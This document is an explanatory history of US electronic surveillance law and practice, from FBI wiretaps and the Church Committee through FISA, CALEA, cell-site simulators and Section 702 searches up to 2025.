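The FBI also had its own wiretaps and hidden microphones, and no court approved those it used for intelligence. The Church Committee concluded that officials told the intelligence agencies to investigate "subversive" activities and then usually left them to decide which activities were subversive. The agencies could often also decide when to tap or bug someone and when to stop. The committee reported that FBI headquarters built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files and opened 65,000 in 1972 alone.

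The best-known target was Martin Luther King Jr., whom the FBI first watched for communist influence and later for political intelligence for the president and material to destroy him as a critic. In October 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved taps on King's home and on the offices of his civil rights organization, after the FBI warned that one of King's advisers was a secret communist. The bureau then hid microphones in King's hotel rooms. In August 1964 it tapped his room at the Democratic convention in Atlantic City and sent the White House reports on the fight over which Mississippi delegates to seat. That November the FBI mailed King a recording from the hidden microphones and an anonymous letter, which he took as an attempt to drive him to suicide.

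King's name was also on the NSA's watch list. The list included the boxer Muhammad Ali, two newspaper columnists, and Senators Frank Church and Howard Baker, according to the National Security Archive, a research group whose appeal got the names released. Church later chaired the Senate committee that investigated the NSA, and Baker served on it.

### The Keith ruling

In 1972, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on warrantless national security wiretaps in *United States v. United States District Court*, usually called *Keith* after the trial judge. The government had charged Lawrence Plamondon with dynamiting a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and admitted that agents had overheard him on warrantless wiretaps. Attorney General John Mitchell argued that the President could order such taps to protect the country from domestic subversion. The justices rejected that claim without dissent.

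The government had argued that security matters were too subtle for judges and that telling a court about them would risk leaks. Justice Lewis Powell answered that judges already handled secret applications in espionage cases, and that if senior officials could not explain a threat to a court, one might doubt that they had probable cause. He also thought political dissent needed extra protection because the idea of "domestic security" was so vague. In a separate opinion, Justice William O. Douglas cited figures from Senator Edward Kennedy that put the average use of a listening device at 13 days with a court order and between 78 and 209 days without one.

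Powell limited the ruling to domestic groups with no significant connection to a foreign power and expressed no view on the surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. He suggested that Congress could write looser rules for security cases than Title III's and send sensitive applications to a special court.

*Keith* helped to end the NSA's watch lists, although the ruling did not mention the agency. In a 1973 prosecution the government had to admit that it had intercepted some defendants' communications for foreign intelligence, and it dropped the case rather than explain how. The Justice Department's head of criminal prosecutions had not known about the lists until then. The FBI's director argued that *Keith* did not apply because the NSA had not really targeted anyone. The argument was poor, since the FBI itself had supplied most of the names. On October 1 Attorney General Elliot Richardson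 told the NSA that the activity was of questionable legality, and that fall the agency stopped accepting Americans' names. The Church Committee noted that no law prevented the executive branch from starting again.

### Church, Pike and the newspapers

In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists in the United States. Both houses of Congress set up investigations with the power to subpoena witnesses and documents. Church led the Senate's, and Otis Pike of New York eventually led the House's.

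SHAMROCK was still running when the investigations began. In May 1975 a presidential commission gave the Senate committee documents containing hints of the copying room in New York. Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, ended the program that month. The NSA later said the program had lost its value and the risk of exposure had grown. When the committee's staff asked about SHAMROCK in June, the NSA would not confirm that the program existed. In July it offered to tell only Church and the committee's senior Republican about it. Newspapers then published parts of the story, and the NSA gave its first detailed briefing in September.

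A House subcommittee went to the telegraph companies instead. RCA and ITT agreed to testify, then withdrew under government pressure two days before the first hearing. On November 6 Church read his committee's findings into the public record over the NSA's objections. The agency had assured the committee that it had examined all its SHAMROCK papers, but in March 1976, with the final report about to go to press, it disclosed another file that a junior employee had been keeping.

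The presidential commission had concluded that the CIA made no attempt to gather information on Americans while listening for drug traffickers. The Senate committee had access to original documents, and Church's staff found evidence to the contrary in a CIA memorandum from November 1972, which showed that the agency had received Americans' names and telephone numbers from the NSA.

The House voted to keep the Pike Committee's report secret, but it leaked to the press in 1976. The committee recommended a permanent House intelligence committee, disclosure of intelligence budget totals, and limits on the agencies' relationships with police. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Congress then had members and staff whose regular job was to ask the agencies what they were doing.

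### FISA, step by step

In October 1978 Congress passed the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, or FISA. The act created the special court Powell had suggested and gave that court authority over the foreign intelligence cases he had left open.

The agency that wants the surveillance, usually the FBI or the NSA, prepares an application, which the Attorney General must approve. A judge must then find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. "Foreign power" covers governments and international terrorist groups. The test is stricter for US persons, meaning citizens, permanent residents and American organizations. The government needs evidence that they are involved in secret intelligence activities, sabotage or terrorism on a foreign power's behalf, and it may not target them solely for activities that the First Amendment protects. The evidence of crime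 can still be weaker than Title III requires.

The court originally had seven federal district judges, who heard only the government's side. An order against an individual lasts up to 90 days, and one against a foreign government up to a year. In an emergency the Attorney General could start surveillance without an order, but had to apply to the court for one within 24 hours. Surveillance of lines that only foreign powers use needs no court order.

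The judge must also approve minimization rules, which differ from those for police wiretaps. Police keep every recording in case it is needed at trial, but agencies operating under FISA are supposed to destroy irrelevant material about US persons and usually leave their names out of reports.

FISA made it a crime for officials to conduct electronic surveillance without legal authority, and it let people they targeted illegally sue. Congress also repealed the Title III passage about the President's power and declared that FISA and the criminal wiretap law were the "exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance in the country. This clause was meant to stop presidents from authorizing surveillance on their own authority, as they had since Roosevelt, but President George W. Bush still authorized surveillance outside FISA after 2001. Congress later added a provision, now in the U.S. Code's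 title *War and National Defense*, that requires any further exception to be explicit.

FISA's definitions covered much of what the NSA had done. The agency now needed a court order to take telegrams from a company's New York office or to put a known American in the United States on a watch list. But *The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1984), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's review of the law's first five years, lists large gaps. FISA did not cover physical searches or surveillance of Americans abroad. It also left out international radio links unless the NSA was targeting a particular American, so the agency could still collect Americans' calls while looking for something else.

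Like Title III, FISA both restricted surveillance and made it easier. No warrantless intelligence wiretap had targeted an American citizen since 1976, when the Attorney General announced that there were none, and agents feared lawsuits. FISA ended that pause, and an NSA official told the committee that worries about personal liability had "substantially receded."

### A court that never refused

The FISA court approved 319 applications in 1980 and 549 in 1983. It rejected no applications for electronic surveillance in its first five years, although a judge modified at least one. Critics came to call the court a rubber stamp, while its defenders replied that weak applications never reached it.

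The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence took the second view. FBI supervisors and lawyers reviewed each proposal, then Justice Department attorneys reviewed it informally and could reject it or send it back. The committee examined proposals rejected at this stage. It also examined a selection of applications to surveil Americans and found that they met the law's standards. The court's legal adviser and judges sometimes asked for more information. In 1981 the court also ruled that it had no authority to approve physical searches, after approving three the year before.

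That is decent evidence of care, but almost all of it comes from people inside the system. Outsiders can't tell how much filtering Justice Department lawyers did, because there is no public count of the proposals they turned away. The senators could check whether an application contained enough facts to justify an order, but they were less likely to discover that the FBI had left facts out, because no one appeared in court to speak for the target.

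The charge that judges rubber-stamp FISA applications is no easier to prove, because proof requires an example of a bad application that a judge signed. Unlike people tapped under Title III, most FISA targets never learn of the surveillance unless the government prosecutes them. The judges who reviewed FISA surveillance in early prosecutions upheld it, but they usually examined the papers in private, and one appeals court held that the government's stated purpose deserved "only minimal scrutiny." The cases prosecutors choose to bring are also likely to be among the stronger ones.

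The Intercept's *Under Surveillance* (2014) published details of a leaked NSA spreadsheet of 7,485 email addresses that the government had monitored between 2002 and 2008. One belonged to Nihad Awad, the head of a large Muslim civil rights organization. The leak did not settle the matter, because the spreadsheet showed whom the government had watched but not the evidence that a judge would have seen.

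The court's weak oversight after it approved surveillance is better documented. Its judges could check whether agencies followed the minimization rules, but they told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that they did little more than ask occasional questions. They had not examined any of the Justice Department's reports on compliance.

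## Phone interception and tracking equipment reaches local police, 1994–2026

Title III and FISA governed when and how the government could tap a telephone, but both depended on the phone company being able to find the right line and connect agents to it. By the early 1990s the FBI was warning Congress that digital networks made this harder, and in 1994 Congress required carriers to build interception into their equipment. By then the Harris Corporation, a Florida defense contractor, was already offering police a radio device that could pick out a mobile phone without a carrier's help. Local police came to use both carrier interception and the radio device, but for about twenty years few of the rules for wiretaps applied to the device.

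### What CALEA made phone companies build

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, or CALEA, set out what carriers had to be able to do when police had a court order, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* explains. It gave the police no new authority to listen. A carrier had to isolate one customer's calls quickly, along with the numbers dialed and received, and deliver both to the police without the customer noticing and without exposing anyone else's communications. The Attorney General would decide how many taps a network had to be able to run at once.

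CALEA also required a court order and the action of a phone company employee to start a tap on the company's premises. This was a weak barrier, since phone company staff had helped police tap lines illegally for decades, but it meant that someone outside the police knew about each tap.

Carriers were supposed to comply by October 1998, but arguments over the details pushed the final deadline to June 2002. The FBI, which ran the program for the Attorney General, wanted more than the industry thought the law required. Manufacturers adopted their own technical standard in 1997 over police objections. The FBI then asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, for eleven more capabilities and got six. One let police hear everyone on a target's conference call, including people on hold. Privacy groups objected to the standard's requirement that carriers report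 which cell tower a phone was using at the start and end of each call, but the FCC kept it.

Congress had excluded internet providers from CALEA. In 2004 a group of police agencies asked the FCC to apply the law to some of them, arguing that people were using the internet in place of the telephone. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) extended the law, without another vote in Congress, to broadband companies with their own networks and to internet calling services that connect to ordinary phone numbers. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2006, and companies had until May 2007 to comply.

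The European Union adopted a similar list of interception requirements in January 1995, and Europe's telecommunications standards body turned such lists into technical specifications. Manufacturers then built interception into the phone exchanges they sold around the world, including to countries whose courts did little to control its use. In 2008 the Finnish-German company Nokia Siemens Networks supplied a monitoring center to an Iranian phone operator.

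### Athens and Salt Typhoon

Vodafone's Greek network got its interception software this way, in an upgrade to its exchanges from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. Vodafone had not bought the separate system for managing and logging lawful taps. From 2004 until March 2005, intruders used the software to copy the calls of about 100 people to a set of prepaid phones. Those tapped included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, several of his ministers and the mayor of Athens.

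Ericsson discovered the intrusion while investigating text messages that had failed to arrive. Vodafone removed the intruders' program within days, which made it much harder to find out who had been listening. Greece's communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in 2006, and in 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy official.

In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into American carriers and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The next month the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed that the hackers had copied some information about law enforcement requests. The agencies said the hackers had also stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly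 in government or politics. China denied involvement.

The Greek affair is better evidence than Salt Typhoon that built-in interception is dangerous, because the Greek intruders used the interception function itself to listen. The Salt Typhoon hackers stole a lot of data that any carrier would hold, with or without CALEA. But a carrier's wiretap records are especially valuable to a foreign intelligence service, since they can show which of its agents the FBI has found.

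In December 2024, in response to Salt Typhoon, CISA advised officials likely to be targets to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which a carrier cannot read and so cannot hand over under CALEA. The FCC responded in January 2025 by ruling that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, but it withdrew the ruling that November, after a change of administration.

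### What a cell-site simulator does

A cell-site simulator is a device that poses as a mobile phone tower. Police often call it a StingRay, after Harris's best-known model. Phones regularly identify themselves to the nearest tower so that the network can route calls to them. The simulator sends out a stronger signal than the real towers, and the phones around it respond with their unique serial numbers (Pell and Soghoian, *A Lot More Than a Pen Register, and Less Than a Wiretap*, 2013). The operator can also locate each phone, even inside a house.

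Police use the device in two ways. If they know a phone's number, they can drive around with the device until they find the phone. If they know the person but not the phone, they can run the device wherever they see that person and look for a serial number that appears repeatedly. Agents in a Chicago investigation used the second method three times, in three different places.

The simulator also collects the serial numbers and locations of bystanders' phones. Harris sold optional software for intercepting call content, but Pell and Soghoian knew of no public evidence that American police used it. Intercepting content on the phone itself requires spyware, which is sold in a separate market.

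A carrier that receives a court order knows about the surveillance, keeps a copy of what it hands over and can challenge a demand it considers excessive. A cell-site simulator collects data without the carrier's involvement, so only the operator knows that the search took place or what it collected. Police could therefore bypass CALEA's safeguard, which depended on a carrier employee.

### From Harris to the police

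*USA Today* reported in 2013 that Harris had first developed StingRays for military and spy agencies. This is probably right, but there is little public record of early military use. By 1991, Harris was already marketing an earlier device, the TriggerFish, at a conference for police technicians. The FBI used a TriggerFish in 1995 to find the fugitive hacker Kevin Mitnick. The US Marshals Service, which hunts fugitives, later flew cell-site simulators in small planes that could collect data from tens of thousands of phones in one flight.

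Some local police departments bought the equipment with their own money, including Houston's, which spent hundreds of thousands of dollars. Others used homeland security grants. Many borrowed it. Truthout describes departments that were lent devices in return for a promise of secrecy, and Florida police got help from the marshals. In California, the Alameda County prosecutor let the Oakland police use the office's Hailstorm, a newer Harris model. MuckRock, a site that publishes government records, found that the nearby city of Fremont had also signed up.

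By 2016, at least 13 federal agencies and 50 state or local police forces had used cell-site simulators, according to Criminal Legal News. A House committee reported that year that the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security together owned 434 of them. Tracking phones through their carriers has always been much more common. *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law* (Slobogin and Brayne, 2023) cites a national survey in which 75 percent of police departments said they used some kind of cell phone tracking.

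### The nondisclosure agreements

Harris could not sell a StingRay to a police department until the FBI agreed. Katz-Lacabe, a privacy activist who collects police records, published an FBI letter that describes the procedure. Under an April 2010 agreement between Harris and the FBI, the company notified the bureau of each planned sale, and the police department had to sign a nondisclosure agreement with the FBI before Harris could deliver the "state-and-local version" of the product.

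The agreements covered what police could tell courts. The one signed by the sheriff in Erie County, New York, required the office to seek dismissal of a criminal case, if the FBI asked, rather than reveal information about the device. This gave a federal security agency a say in whether a local prosecution went ahead. The FBI probably cared about secrecy and helped Harris as a side effect, although The Baffler's *Stingrays, ShotSpotters, and Our New Relentless Surveillance* accuses the bureau of acting as the company's sales agent.

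Police in Florida misled judges about their use of simulators. Emails made public in 2014 show that officers agreed, at the marshals' request, to attribute information from a simulator to "a confidential source." When the ACLU, a civil liberties group, asked the Sarasota police for their applications to use the device, the marshals took the records away before anyone could inspect them.

Prosecutors also gave up evidence and whole cases. In Tallahassee, a man who had robbed a marijuana dealer with a BB gun faced at least four years in prison. After the judge ordered the police to show the device to his lawyers, prosecutors offered him six months' probation. In 2015, St. Louis prosecutors dropped robbery charges against three people shortly before an officer was due to answer questions about a simulator, but they denied that this was the reason.

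The most complete figures come from Baltimore. In November 2014 a detective there refused to tell a judge how police had found a phone, citing the agreement with the FBI. The judge threatened to hold him in contempt, and prosecutors withdrew the evidence. The following April another detective testified that the department had used its simulator about 4,300 times since 2007, or more than 500 times a year. That eight-year total slightly exceeds the number of wiretaps that judges nationwide approved in 2015. Police had used the simulator in murder and kidnapping cases, but also to find stolen phones.

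Defenders of the secrecy argued that criminals would learn to evade the device if they knew how it worked. A federal judge in Arizona accepted this argument in the case of Daniel Rigmaiden, whom prosecutors accused of claiming tax refunds in the names of hundreds of dead people. The FBI had used a StingRay to find the wireless card in Rigmaiden's laptop. Representing himself from jail, Rigmaiden worked out what the agents had done and demanded details. The judge refused to order disclosure, writing that it would "hamper future law enforcement efforts," and in 2013 declined to exclude the evidence. Rigmaiden pleaded guilty the next year and was sentenced to time served.

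A group of technologists, including Christopher Soghoian, told the court that the details were already public and that anyone could cheaply modify an ordinary phone to detect such a device. Stephanie Pell and Soghoian developed the point in *Your Secret Stingray's No Secret Anymore* (2014). In the early 1990s anyone with a radio scanner could listen to mobile calls, and Congress banned the sale of new scanners instead of making the networks secure. Pell and Soghoian warned that foreign governments, criminals and tabloid newspapers would soon have simulators too, and that the FBI's secrecy was protecting the weakness that simulators exploit. Butler's *Stingray Stung* lists at least ten companies besides Harris that were making the devices. The secrecy seems to have kept judges uninformed more than it limited the technology's spread.

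### Warrants arrive

Until 2001 the Justice Department held that police could use a simulator without a court's permission. The Patriot Act of that year widened the law on pen registers, devices that record the numbers a phone dials, and the department then told prosecutors to get a pen register order. Such an order is much easier to get than a warrant, because the judge has to sign it once the prosecutor certifies that the information is relevant to an investigation. CALEA had barred police from using such an order alone to get a customer's location from a carrier, but with a simulator they could use the same kind of order to collect the location themselves.

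A judge who did not know what the device was had little basis for objecting to it. In 2012, however, a federal magistrate in Texas rejected an application because it did not explain the technology or what would happen to bystanders' data. Pell and Soghoian argue that Congress was no better informed than judges and needed a formal way to learn about new surveillance methods and the legal theories behind them.

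After the press reports and court fights of 2014, the rules changed quickly. In *Cellphone tracking*, Pagels counted nine states that required a warrant for simulators, and Washington and California passed laws in 2015. That September the Justice Department adopted a policy requiring its agents to get a warrant except in emergencies. They also had to tell the judge how the device works, delete bystanders' data on a set schedule, and never collect the content of calls. Homeland Security followed in October. A later administration could change these internal rules, and they did not bind local police working on their own.

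In *State v. Andrews*, decided in March 2016, a Maryland appeals court became the first appellate court to throw out evidence because police had used a simulator without a warrant. Baltimore police wanted Kerron Andrews for attempted murder and had a pen register order for his phone. They used a Hailstorm simulator to trace him to a house, where they found him and a gun. The court held that people reasonably expect the police not to turn their phones into tracking devices. It also condemned the FBI nondisclosure agreement, because a judge cannot decide whether a search is reasonable without knowing how the police will conduct it.

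In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held, five to four, that police generally need a warrant to get a suspect's past locations from a phone company. Investigators had obtained 127 days of records. The majority limited its ruling to records covering a week or more and expressly did not decide on real-time tracking, so the decision did not settle the law on cell-site simulators.

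The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery had made Google identify phones that were near the bank around the time of the crime. The government argued that obtaining only a couple of hours of data did not count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected this argument, reasoning that the Fourth Amendment does not depend on how much information the police obtain. Neither case involved a simulator, but after *Chatrie* police would find it hard to defend using one without a warrant on the grounds that they used it for only a few minutes.

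According to *Chatrie*, Google received its first demand of this kind in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, though no court had ordered it to, Google began storing location histories on users' own phones, and it says it can no longer answer such demands.

Local use of simulators seems to have declined after the rules changed. Harris, by then called L3Harris, stopped selling them to local police, and some departments turned to a Canadian manufacturer. Techdirt's *Court Shuts Down Federal Officers Who Wanted To Run A Stingray Device* (2026) attributes the decline mostly to the warrant requirements. That is plausible, but newer phone networks also made the devices less effective, and nobody publishes a national count of their use, like the Wiretap Report, that could separate the two causes. Even after the reforms, the FBI was still pressing police to keep the devices out of court,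 according to Techdirt's *The FBI Is Still Pretending Stingrays Are Super Secret Cop Spy Tech* (2023).

### Compliance and immigration enforcement

Homeland Security's inspector general examined how well the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had followed the new rules in 2020 and 2021. *Secret Service and ICE Did Not Always Adhere to Statute and Policies* (2023) found that the agencies had sometimes used simulators without the required court orders. Part of the problem was that the department's policy let agents skip the warrant in urgent situations, while the pen register law has its own definition of an emergency and still requires an order within 48 hours. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, called the surveillance illegal. Redactions in the public version of the audit make it hard to judge how common the violations were.

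ICE's use of the devices drew more attention after President Trump returned to office in 2025 and expanded deportations. That May, the agency agreed to pay more than $800,000 for vehicles equipped with simulators. In Utah, its agents got a warrant to use one to find a Venezuelan man the government wanted to deport. Quintin (2026) argues in *ICE Is Going on a Surveillance Shopping Spree* that as long as companies sell such tools, governments with authoritarian aims will find them irresistible.

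Two cases from 2026 show how much the effect of a warrant requirement depends on what the judge knows. In June, federal agents asked a magistrate judge in Ohio for permission to run a cell-site simulator in Akron around the clock for up to 30 days to identify a suspect's phones. They listed five places, two of them densely populated, and promised not to investigate anyone else's phone and to delete the extra data. The judge refused, finding that the warrant would expose thousands of people and give agents "unbridled discretion to examine the movements of private citizens," according to This Week in Security's *U.S. judge denied feds a month-long warrant to snoop on the phones*.

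The other case involved Jerome Richardson, a 21-year-old student who had helped the journalist Don Lemon cover a protest against ICE at a church in St. Paul, Minnesota. Prosecutors accused Richardson of joining the protest and conspiring to violate the worshippers' civil rights. Richardson said he was there only as Lemon's producer. Yemi reports in *Trump DOJ caught using false claims in explosive court revelation* that federal judges in Minnesota and Pennsylvania approved warrants to find him with a simulator, the second two days before he turned himself in. It is unclear whether agents ever switched the device on.

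The agents claimed in sworn statements that video showed Richardson, Lemon and another journalist chanting with the protesters. Prosecutors later conceded that the two journalists had not chanted. Raw Story's *‘Appalling’* (2026) reports that, according to the second journalist's lawyers, the government admitted that the false claim appeared in at least 15 warrant applications. There is no proof that the agents knew it was false. The judge in Ohio could see from the application that it covered too many people, but a judge could not have seen from the Richardson papers that the description of the video was wrong.

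## Bulk collection and domestic searches of intelligence data, 2001–2026

Since 2001, intelligence data has reached other agencies largely through shared access. An FBI agent needs only a login and permission to search communications that the NSA gathered for foreign intelligence, because the FBI's own computers hold a copy of part of the collection. The agent doesn't have to buy or borrow equipment, as police do when they want to use a cell-site simulator. Three programs supplied much of this data.

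| | President's program, 2001–2007 | Section 215 phone records, 2006–2015 | Section 702, from 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went in | International calls and emails with a suspected al-Qaeda link; phone and internet records in bulk | Numbers, times and lengths of Americans' calls | Messages of chosen foreigners abroad, including those they exchange with Americans |
| Who approved | The President, about every 45 days | The FISA court, every 90 days | The FISA court approves the rules yearly; agencies choose the targets |
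| What the agencies stored | Messages and records, at the NSA | Five years of records, at the NSA | Unedited messages, at the NSA, FBI, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center |
| Who could search | NSA analysts, who sent tips to the FBI and CIA | NSA analysts, starting from an approved number | Trained staff at all four agencies, each in its own copy |

### From presidential orders to court orders

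President George W. Bush authorized the first program on October 4, 2001, relying on his powers as commander in chief. The attorney general had to certify each renewal as lawful. In March 2004 James Comey, acting for the hospitalized attorney general, refused to do so. Bush renewed the program anyway, then changed it after senior officials threatened to resign. The *New York Times* revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, and by early 2007 the administration had persuaded the FISA court to approve each part of the program under existing law.

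Few of the tips were useful to the FBI. In a sample from 2001 to 2004, 1.2 percent had helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspect or recruit an informant, according to a report by inspectors general that the government released in 2015.

Bulk collection of phone records came under the FISA court's authority in May 2006. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records that were relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that everyone's call records were relevant, because analysts might need any of them to trace a terrorist's contacts, and the court agreed in secret. A search had to start from a number that one of 22 NSA officials had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. The analyst could then see contacts up to three steps from that number. If everyone had 75 contacts, the third step would reach 421,875 numbers. In 2009 the NSA admitted that it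 had been checking new records daily against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard.

### How an American's email reaches an FBI agent

In 2008, Congress added Section 702 to FISA and gave immunity from lawsuits to the companies that had helped with Bush's program. Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification to the FISA court that describes the kinds of intelligence they want and the rules for choosing targets and for keeping and searching the results. If the court approves, the agencies can order American phone and internet companies to hand over foreigners' communications without returning to court for each target.

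The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimates that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023. FISA orders that require probable cause covered 606 targets in 2025.

Suppose an exporter in Ohio emails a parts dealer in Istanbul. An NSA analyst suspects the dealer of buying for a foreign weapons program and writes down why the dealer is probably a foreigner abroad who has information about the program. The NSA then orders the dealer's American email provider to hand over the messages in the account. These include the exporter's email, though nobody suspects the exporter of anything.

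The FBI gets a copy only if the dealer is relevant to one of its open, full national security investigations. In 2025 it received data on 3.02 percent of targets, or roughly 10,600. Suppose an FBI agent hears that the exporter may be helping a foreign government evade sanctions and wants to search the database for the exporter's address. This would be a US-person query. The agent must choose to include Section 702 data, mark the address as an American's, and write down specific facts that make the search likely to return foreign intelligence. An FBI lawyer must approve the search before it is run. The search then returns the email to Istanbul, and a Justice Department lawyer reviews the search within 180 days. No judge considers the exporter at any stage. If the agent were looking only for evidence of an ordinary crime, such as tax fraud, the 2024 reform law would forbid the search, with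 narrow exceptions.

ODNI stresses that a query collects nothing new. Critics reply that the agent would have needed a warrant or an individual FISA order to get the exporter's email directly. Courts have begun to side with the critics. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that such searches raise a separate Fourth Amendment question, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article by advocates of a warrant rule. The trial judge later found the FBI's searches in that case unconstitutional, but let prosecutors keep the evidence because the agents acted in good faith.

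### Tips to drug agents

Other agencies can receive intelligence without access to the database. In August 2013 Reuters described the Special Operations Division, a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) that worked with about two dozen agencies, including the NSA, the CIA and the FBI. The unit passed on leads from intelligence intercepts, wiretaps, informants and phone records. An agent might learn only that a certain truck would be at a certain place, and would ask the state police to find a reason to stop it. Agents then described the case as if it had begun with the traffic stop, a practice they called "parallel construction". The unit instructed them in writing to keep its role out of reports and testimony.

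DEA officials defended the practice as a legal way to protect sources. But a defendant who does not know about an intercept cannot ask a judge whether it was lawful. The documents did not show how many of the tips came from the NSA.

Prosecutors also failed to tell defendants when evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. FISA requires this notice when the government uses such evidence at trial, and the government's lawyer assured the Supreme Court in 2012 that defendants would get it. No defendant received notice until October 2013, after the lawyer discovered that the assurance was wrong and pressed the Justice Department to change its practice.

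Methods passed in both directions between drug enforcement and the NSA. *USA Today* reported in 2015 that the DEA had collected records of Americans' calls to as many as 116 countries starting in 1992, using subpoenas that no judge reviewed. According to the newspaper, the DEA program became a model for the NSA's phone records program. The Justice Department shut down the DEA program in September 2013, after Snowden's disclosures made it hard to defend.

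The 2024 law made drug trafficking an official purpose of Section 702 by expanding the definition of foreign intelligence to include international trafficking in drugs that cause overdose deaths. In February 2025 the FISA court refused the first certification for this purpose because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not protect Americans' information strongly enough. It approved a revised version in April. Only the NSA and CIA may receive the unedited data collected under the certification.

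### What Snowden's disclosures changed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of classified documents. One of the first to appear was a FISA court order requiring a Verizon company to hand over all its customers' call records daily.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, investigated the phone records program and reported in January 2014. It could not find one case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The strongest example it found was a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him without the program. The board's findings are stronger evidence than the NSA's earlier claims of success, because the board had access to the classified files. Three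 of its five members concluded that the program was illegal.

The leaked order also made it possible to challenge the program in an ordinary court. Months before Snowden's disclosures, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was monitoring them. The ACLU, a Verizon customer, could now use the order to show that its records were being collected. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court held that Section 215 did not permit the program, because nearly everyone's records could not all be relevant to an investigation. The court did not decide whether the program was constitutional.

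Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act less than a month later. Under the act, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order naming a specific search term to get the call records of a suspect's contacts and those people's contacts. Even so, the agency collected more than 500 million call records in 2017 under orders covering 40 targets. In 2018 it deleted all the call records it had received under the act since 2015, because companies had sent some it had no right to hold, and it stopped using the system soon afterward. Section 215 expired under its sunset clause in March 2020, and Congress has not revived it. The clause worked in this case partly because the NSA no longer wanted the program.

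In Britain the documents showed that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, was tapping undersea cables in bulk. Parliament responded with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which wrote bulk interception into law and required a judicial commissioner to approve warrants that ministers had signed. It also let the government make internet companies keep records for up to a year of the services their customers connect to. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), which concerned the older system, the European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception in principle but found three faults: no independent body approved the warrants, applications did not list the kinds of search terms to be used, and analysts needed no prior approval to search for a particular person. By then the 2016 Act had dealt with at least the first.

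Exposure ended one American program, but the main British one continued on a firmer legal basis. Section 702 also continued with fairly small changes, and its number of targets has since grown.

### Buying data from brokers

Agencies can also buy Americans' data. Data brokers collect browsing records, phone locations from apps and much else, and sell them to advertisers and governments. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in January 2021 that it did not think the *Carpenter* warrant rule for phone locations applied to data it bought. It had searched purchased records of phones in the United States five times in two and a half years. The NSA acknowledged in a letter published in January 2024 that it bought records of Americans' internet connections.

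The agencies need no court approval for these purchases. An expert panel that advised the director of national intelligence found in 2022 that the agencies did not know how much of this data they were buying. Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2023 that Customs and Border Protection, ICE and the Secret Service had used purchased location data without following their own privacy rules. The House voted in April 2024 to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never took up the bill.

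Advertisers and app makers built this market for their own purposes, and security agencies became customers. Limits on what the NSA may collect therefore do not reduce the supply.

### Why the FBI's searches fell

The FBI reports its US-person queries for 12-month periods ending in November. The figures below come from ODNI and from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025).

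| Year | FBI US-person queries | New controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Systems leave out Section 702 data unless the user asks for it; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more searches |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior officials approve searches about politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Escalating penalties for careless searches; lawyers approve all batches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Reform law requires approval of every US-person query |
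| 2025 | 7,413 | |

Many of the early searches were improper. Agents looked up people arrested in the 2020 racial justice protests, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Some agents did not realize they were searching intelligence data, because the system included it automatically.

The change in counting method does not explain the fall. The FBI once counted every search, which gave up to 3.4 million for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022. It now counts each name, phone number or address only once per year, however often agents search for it, and all the figures in the table use this method. Just Security mixes the two methods in reporting a 97.5 percent fall, but the error hardly matters because the newer method shows a 95 percent drop from 2022 to 2024. If one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American,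 the FBI counts all 50 as US-person queries. In 2021 it ran huge batches for a single investigation of foreign hackers, which inflated that year's peak.

The 2024 law took effect on April 20, almost five months into the reporting year, which was too late to have started the fall in FBI queries. At the 2023 rate, the FBI would have made about 22,000 queries by then, but it made only 5,518 in the whole year. The rate must therefore have dropped by at least three quarters before the law took effect. The FISA court had already noted the decline in an April 4 opinion.

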